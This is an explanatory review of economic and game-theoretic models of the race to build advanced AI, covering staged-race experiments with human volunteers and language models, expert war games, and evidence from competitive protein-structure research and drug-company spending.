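Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as before, so Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race.

In the model, if audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the laboratories would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because speed would be less dangerous. A successful safety policy can therefore make capability rise faster in the model. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

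A voluntary slowdown by one laboratory does much less than a common rule. If one laboratory cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. That would achieve 27% of the improvement from binding all three. Rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the business each laboratory keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's numbers are exactly on the dividing line, so the model gives little guidance about how real companies would respond.

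If laboratories immediately published every capability finding, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But in practice they publish late and keep some research private, and publishing everything would also share their findings with foreign rivals.

Gan's conclusion about the Accord is convincing as far as incentives go, but the model does not include the audits themselves. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company to stop training until it fixed the problem, which would slow that company even though its incentives had not changed.

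### Racing at an expected loss

In Gan's model a greater danger makes laboratories more willing to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at the last step of a race. Two players must decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's intellectual work. Deployment costs I. With probability p the AGI is safe and produces a value of V, of which the player who did not deploy receives a share q. Otherwise it brings ruin, which costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

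Leader: (1 − q)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: qpV − (1 − p)D

The ruin term, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2q)p], however large D is. But V must exceed [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − q)p] for the leader to expect a better outcome than if nobody deployed. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", a player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

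For example, suppose p is 0.8, I is 1, D is 20 and the follower gets nothing. Each player prefers leading to following once V passes 1.25, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 6.25. At V = 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling D to 40 leaves the lower threshold unchanged and raises the upper one to 11.25. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

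This result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. The follower faces ruin because its rival has gone ahead. If a player's restraint persuaded its rival to hold back too, the alternative to leading would be a payoff of zero, and D would matter again. Tan defends the assumption by starting the analysis with the race already under way, and contrasts this approach with a model from the research organisation RAND, in which players choose before the race starts and can settle into mutual restraint. The cancellation therefore applies to companies that are sure their rivals will go ahead even if they themselves hold back.

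The cancellation also requires both players to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it gains an extra amount from leading, equal to D times the difference in their probabilities of safety. Suppose the player in the example puts its rival's chance of safety at 0.7 instead of 0.8. The extra gain is then 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the AGI had no commercial value. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who justify racing in this way. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival's AGI would be safer would have a reason to hold back, and that reason would be stronger with a larger D.

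Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is to make the leader post collateral worth twice D, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 44% of V would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Inspections alone would calm the players only while both were far from AGI, because a follower that could see its rival was almost ready might rush out an unsafe system.

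### The number of competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that firms may race at an expected loss, but only when there are enough of them. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

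Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk, because a larger share goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below it, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, while above it they raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry with many firms safer and one with few firms more dangerous.

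The finding that more firms mean more risk does not depend on the fixed pool. In Gan's model, every new laboratory brings its own computing power, and the hurdle for accepting a month's delay still rises from 5.0% with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. But Gan assumes that each laboratory accounts for a smaller part of the danger as others join. If each laboratory's danger stays fixed instead, laboratories may put a smaller share into research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five laboratories.

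Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier found the reverse in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the loosest choice sets the danger for everyone. Being more careful than the least careful player only reduces a player's own chance of winning, so all players end up equally reckless. With more players, a small loosening is less likely to win the prize, while the player's own loss in a catastrophe stays the same. Recklessness is therefore greatest with two players and falls as others join, provided no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

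The table compares three of the models. For Armstrong and colleagues' model, it uses full enmity, µ = 1, and known capabilities. For Polborn's, it uses the safest equilibrium when the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

| Chance of disaster | Two competitors | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Gan | 53% | 75% | 81% |
| Polborn | 7% | 6% | 5% |

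The risk levels are not comparable because they follow from different chosen inputs. Polborn's figures are low partly because a small advantage has little effect on who wins in this example. If the formula that decides the winner gave that advantage ten times as much weight, the risk with two players would be about 42%, even without a larger prize.

The models differ on whether merging three companies into two would make AI safer. In Polborn's model, as in the others, rivalry creates the danger, since a single developer would make safer choices than two competitors. The case for a single joint project is therefore stronger than the case for a merger that leaves two rivals.

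## Models in which rivals choose to hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would do the same. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. If the two men meant it, their companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because in that game each side would rather keep going when the other stops.

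### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

The same race can be either game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by cutting precautions. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a hastily built AGI.

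Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 4 if A is 12, B is 2 and x is 0.1. If the shared cost is only 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 2) | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to baseline | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

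Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 7.

If the shared cost is 6, the rivals are in a trust dilemma. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

| Trust dilemma (c = 6) | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to baseline | 7, 7 | −3, 5 |
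| Country 1 accelerates | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

Now each country prefers to keep the baseline pace if the other does, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 67% chance that its rival will. In general, the minimum probability is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared cost. If the shared cost were 20, the minimum would be 20%.

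### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to build superintelligence before China make racing self-defeating. The paper accepts both assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first.

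A government that expected to be permanently outmatched would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories first, even at some risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own developer if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

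If governments see all of these risks as threats to both sides' survival, each should prefer restraint as long as the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The argument is weaker for companies. A company that wants to be first for ordinary commercial reasons, and does not expect anyone to gain a decisive advantage, need not accept the argument's assumptions.

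In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. Initially, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because it brings nuclear instability and leaves less time for safety research. They lower racing alone to 3 because a small lead might not bring dominance and a rival could steal the model's weights or sabotage the project. They raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

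Only the last change, which adds the value of cooperation, produces a trust dilemma. Before it, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Advocates of racing doubt the value of cooperation, but the conclusion need not depend on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the added danger only when both countries race. A lone racer could also lose control of its AI, and including that risk would produce a trust dilemma without the last change.

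*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates how large the risk of losing control must be for a developer to do better by holding back when its rival does. Mutual restraint is worth 0, winning is worth W, and losing control, which happens with probability q, is worth −D. Racing against a restrained rival is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is as bad as winning is good. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

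This calculation leaves out the benefits of superintelligence that the world would forgo by not building it. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who built it quickly could live far longer instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought that way would value winning more and accept more risk.

### The reply from those who would race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable close to superintelligence. A country could break out of the agreement and use AI to improve AI very quickly, and a rival only months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can hold in reserve and use to strike back if attacked. In Ash's view, building AGI and using it are the same act. If one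 country secretly builds an AGI and keeps it under control, it wins, because a rival that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

This can justify racing even in a trust dilemma. In the second table, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets −3. If it got −23 instead, it would still prefer to hold back when its rival does, but it would have to be 92% sure that the rival will hold back, up from 67%. A government that is less sure than that could have good reason to race even if it sincerely wants both sides to stop.

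In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, but an agreement that cut the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Tan's model, by contrast, assumes that the rival will race.

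### Firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, models firms that can hold back, watch their rival and speed up again if necessary. A single choice between racing and restraint does not allow for this. In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and their capability is the total of their past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises on its own at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

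There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard rate, λ, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause, the danger remains until the threshold rises to the more capable firm's level, because they still have the systems they have already built.

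Racing makes a firm's profits grow at rate α and reduces its rival's growth rate by a smaller amount, β. Slower development has proportionally smaller effects. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a strategy they call pacing. When both firms are at the threshold, they advance with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader slows or pauses to let it, as long as the leader doesn't lose too much by waiting. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safe pace that both firms can keep.

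In a simple case, α is 30% a year, β 20%, r 15% and g 0.5, and the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold with profits of 1 a year.

- If both pace, profits grow by 0.5 × (30% − 20%) = 5% a year without danger. They are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10.
- If both race, profits grow by 10% a year but may end at any time. They are worth 1/(0.15 + λ − 0.10).

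| Hazard rate, λ | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

The outcome changes at hazard rates of 5% and 15%. When both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 5 percentage points of profit growth, or (1 − g)(α − β). A hazard below 5% is a smaller loss than that, so either firm would abandon pacing. When only one firm slows, it loses 15 points, or (1 − g)α. Between 5% and 15%, a firm gains by slowing if its rival will slow too but not if its rival will always race, as in a trust dilemma. Above 15%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races, so constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

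At a hazard rate of 3%, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma either, and better coordination would not slow them down. The public might still want them to slow down, because the model includes only the firms' lost profits from a disaster, not the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8, the two switching points would fall to 2% and 6%, because developing at a safe pace would sacrifice less growth. In Gan's model, more spending on safety led laboratories to speed up. The two results differ less than they seem to, since firms that keep to the threshold also develop faster when it moves faster.

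Pacing becomes harder once firms are far above the threshold. Suppose they are level with each other, λ is 10%, and the threshold needs T years to catch up. If they pause, their profits stop growing and remain at risk until it does, which makes pausing worth 4 + 6e^(−0.25T). Racing is still worth 6.7, so they pause if the threshold will catch up within about 3.2 years and race otherwise. By this reasoning, companies should agree on restraint before they get far ahead of what they can make safe.

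That conclusion depends partly on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the step before it. If each step added more danger than the last, firms far above the threshold might have more reason to stop.

### Hidden capability

Firms in the basic model see each other's progress immediately, so a firm that starts racing gains no head start. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a capability stays hidden until the firm deploys it, a fixed time L after developing it. A firm can therefore race in secret for L years while its rival continues to pace. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps if both race from then on.

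In the numerical case with a 10% hazard rate, breaking away is worth 20 − 13.3e^(−0.05L), which exceeds the 10 from pacing once the lag L is longer than about 5.8 years. At a hazard rate of 6%, breaking away is worth more once the lag is just over one year. When the lag is longer than these thresholds, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each would gain by breaking away, so secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma. At hazard rates of 15% or more, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag, although racing together remains an equilibrium.

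These lags are calculated from invented growth rates, so they are weak evidence of how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate. The model also assumes a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, so it may understate what a company risks by racing in secret. Still, the model gives a reason to let outside inspectors see companies' internal AI systems, because that would shorten the lag.

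In the earlier model, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh found that better monitoring can do harm. If firms see each other stop immediately, both stop by a predictable point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they learn of it slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when the news arrives quickly. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent them from stopping early, while a larger one makes early stopping possible again. When that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

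### Prize, believed risk and visibility

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control must be for states to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk, but one state still reaches superintelligence first. The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states. A value of 2 means that states pause only if a catastrophe is at least twice as bad as a safe win is good.

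| Prize and uncertainty | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty about who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller or less certain prize makes restraint easier. Between the two values in each row, the states are in a trust dilemma. A state that is well ahead may choose to pause while the other keeps racing for a small chance to overtake it.

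A prize also influences rivals more when it is close. In a many-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back if its ordinary returns from doing so are at least 0.22 higher per round than from accelerating alone. When the chance is 50%, they must be at least 2 higher. Companies' ordinary returns probably favour acceleration, because better models attract customers.

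Rivals act on the risk they believe in, whether or not they are right. Open letters, polls and government summits since 2023 show that more people are worried, as Roussel and colleagues point out, but not how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against winning. In the pacing example, a firm that put the hazard rate at 3% would race even if its rival put it at 10%, so the less worried firm could decide the outcome for both.

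Being able to see what rivals are doing matters most when each would hold back if it were sure the others would too. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres, which governments could easily observe from outside. But governments would find it much harder to tell how capable the models inside had become, or whether researchers had found a way to train them with less computing power.

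## Experiments with people and language models in staged races

Mathematical models of AI races assume that competitors weigh the danger and respond sensibly to one another. Researchers can test part of that assumption by recording what people choose in a staged race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online, asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy, and paid them according to the result.

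The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

### The rules of the race

In each round both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each choice also earns a payment for the round, in units worth 2p each.

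| Payment to the player | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has taken more steps wins 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize.

A setback can happen only at the end of the race, when the winner may lose everything they earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who finishes behind faces none.

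Within a single round, Unsafe is always the better choice because it pays 1.4 units more whatever the rival does and gains half a step. Over nine rounds, though, the extra payments total only 12.6 units, while the setback puts a prize of 100 at risk. The table shows a player's expected earnings from a whole race if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
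|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who race by always choosing Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the players are in a trust dilemma, in which each does best by making the same choice as the other.

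Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices across rounds, which makes a rival who always chooses Safe easy to exploit. A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat that rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player can do better by losing on purpose. Starting with Safe and then copying the rival leaves the player half a step behind but with a certain 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival throughout.

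### What people chose

After the first round, people chose Unsafe in 64.0% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is statistically significant. People's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

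People were much less sensitive to the danger than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that both researchers worked on, reports that the simulation, at its main setting, predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% for the three levels of risk. The simulation came close to what people did only when its players barely favoured the strategies that earned more. Race models in which competitors slow down sharply as the danger rises may therefore overstate how strongly people respond to it.

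People tended to copy their rivals, and this was the clearest pattern. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

Race position had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step they were behind. The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind drives risky development. But the same regression implies the opposite for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, whose odds of choosing it again were about 20% higher for each step they were ahead. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, players who were behind were no more likely to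 choose Unsafe, and perhaps slightly less likely.

The effect of falling behind is hard to measure partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders in any round therefore include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start, which could hide a real effect.

The rules could also explain why players who were behind took risks. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk. Such a player may be making a sensible calculation rather than acting out of fear of falling behind. A company that trails in a real AI race has no such protection from a catastrophe.

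The findings about rivals' moves and about position both came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. They warn that the regressions show associations and do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next. They also used the statistical method they had originally registered, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. With that method, players who had just chosen Safe had only about 33% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if their rival had just chosen Unsafe, and neither finding quite reached statistical significance. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking competition caused.

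### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. The first column of figures below gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds. For the second, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each later choice from five facts about the race and measured how much of the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

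| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its opponent was another copy doing the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicated which level of risk applied, which makes Claude appear to have responded to its rival when it had not.

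People also varied far more in how they played than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the language models' instructions describing the company's executive, on a six-level scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

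The follow-up also extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payments changed along with the number of companies, so these results do not settle the theoretical dispute over whether more competitors mean more danger. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 1 unit a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 units a round in a five-company race.

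With no description of the executive, the two models made Unsafe choices at these rates in the larger races:

| Position before the round | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or tied for the lead | 19.7% | 83.6% |
| In the middle | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| Last | 33.1% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. But when the instructions described a risk-loving executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often as the leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the same sorting that complicates the human results, since a company that often chooses Unsafe tends to become the leader.

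Some of these choices may be mistakes. Pham and colleagues tested how well a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but they weren't given the same test, so their choices are poor evidence of strategy. A company that asked a language model how to respond to a rival could get very different advice depending on the model and on one sentence in the prompt.

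### Strategy exercises with experts

Strategy exercises bring in people who know more about AI policy and give them richer choices, but with less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI developers over a series of turns. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events. The designers wanted the game to teach participants about AI and to reveal plausible futures and important decisions, not to measure how often people race.

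The organisers later reviewed 43 games held over four years. They reported that races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world and that players often reached international agreements that proved hard to keep. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises also changed the course of many games. This account draws on the experience of the facilitators, who may remember dramatic games best. They also help decide what happens in a game, so their expectations can influence the patterns they later report.

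*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise in which players act as the US National Security Council. They learn that China has begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company reports passing a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such an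 advantage was real.

Unlike the online experiment, the exercise shows that officials may disagree about what game they are playing. But six runs of one scenario cannot show how common each view is in government, and players were told as part of the scenario that China was racing. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* lists hundreds of simulations of this kind that RAND has run. A larger number helps only if the organisers vary one feature at a time, such as whether China is racing, and record the decisions the same way each time.

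### From paid volunteers to boards, investors and governments

The online experiment's small stakes are a weakness, but it is hard to say which way they bias the result. A volunteer who suffered a setback lost a bonus of about £2 and kept the basic payment. An executive who slows down may lose their job or company, which could make racing more attractive. But they also have more to lose from a disaster, and more time to think than the two minutes players had for each choice.

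Anonymity probably made restraint harder. The players could not talk, make promises or meet again, whereas the heads of AI companies know one another and make public commitments that others can hold them to. They also answer to boards, which can overrule them, and to investors, who can withdraw their money if the company falls behind. An experiment that represents each company as one person cannot show how disagreements between chief executives, boards and investors would be resolved.

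Under the rules, players also knew the size of the risk and saw every Unsafe choice as soon as their rival made it. Real AI companies disagree about how large the danger is and can see a rival's product launches more easily than its shortcuts in testing. If people copy what they see, companies may match their rivals' release dates more closely than their rivals' precautions.

Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about slowing down. Every player had to advance at least one step each round, so nobody could pause. And a setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test whether people would hold back to prevent a disaster that would hit everyone.

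Governments differ most from the players because they can change the rules, for example by requiring inspections, making companies pay for the harm they cause, or setting a common limit. Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing in future experiments whether such measures, including monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown, stop players from copying each other's Unsafe choices.

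## What races and moratoria in other fields show

The volunteers in the staged AI race played for a few pounds, but scientists and companies in other fields have raced for careers and markets, and some of those races are well documented. The clearest evidence that competition makes people cut corners comes from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

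### Rushed protein structures

The first team to publish a protein's structure gets more credit than the second. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank. For most of them, the archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also holds objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the X-ray data contain and how closely the structure fits them.

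Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how attractive each protein would have looked beforehand. They predicted how often other scientists would cite its structure, using the protein's type, gene, source organism and number of earlier papers about it. To check whether attractive proteins drew more rivals, they counted a race whenever a second team had deposited a near-identical structure before the first team's became public. Proteins at the 10th percentile of attractiveness were in a race about 6% of the time, and those at the 90th percentile about 10%.

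Ordinary laboratories took about 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to a finished structure for the less attractive proteins. They finished the more attractive ones about two and a half months sooner, but those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop that size would move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the gap by only about 10%, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear coming second.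 If difficulty explained the whole gap, then as proteins became more attractive, quality should have fallen just as steeply in these groups as in other laboratories.

In the public groups, quality fell much less steeply as proteins became more attractive, and researchers spent longer on attractive proteins instead of hurrying. Hill and Stein estimate from the difference between these groups and other laboratories that competition cut the time spent on attractive proteins by more than four months, or 20%, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because the public groups tended to choose smaller, less studied proteins. But the two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality on the least attractive proteins, where there was little reason to race.

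A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Structural biologists who were told to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on their project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told they probably had no rival. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks. The results were similar in most other fields surveyed. However, fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and those who did may not act as they said they would.

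Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientific teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists rushed anyway, so competitors may cut corners even when second place is worth a good deal.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A poor protein structure does little damage before a better one replaces it, but an unsafe AI system could do harm before anyone corrected it.

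### Drug companies that kept to their budgets

Economics textbooks often use two drug companies chasing the same patent as an example of a race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this example with confidential records from ten large companies covering more than 17 years. The records showed spending on each research programme, such as the search for a particular type of blood-pressure drug.

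One company's increase in spending did not lead its rivals to spend more, and its discoveries did not leave less for them to find, as would be expected in a race. Cockburn explained in *Risk and Return* (Office of Health Economics, 1999) that the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before, and that rivals' spending made no measurable difference. A company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, probably because it learned from their discoveries.

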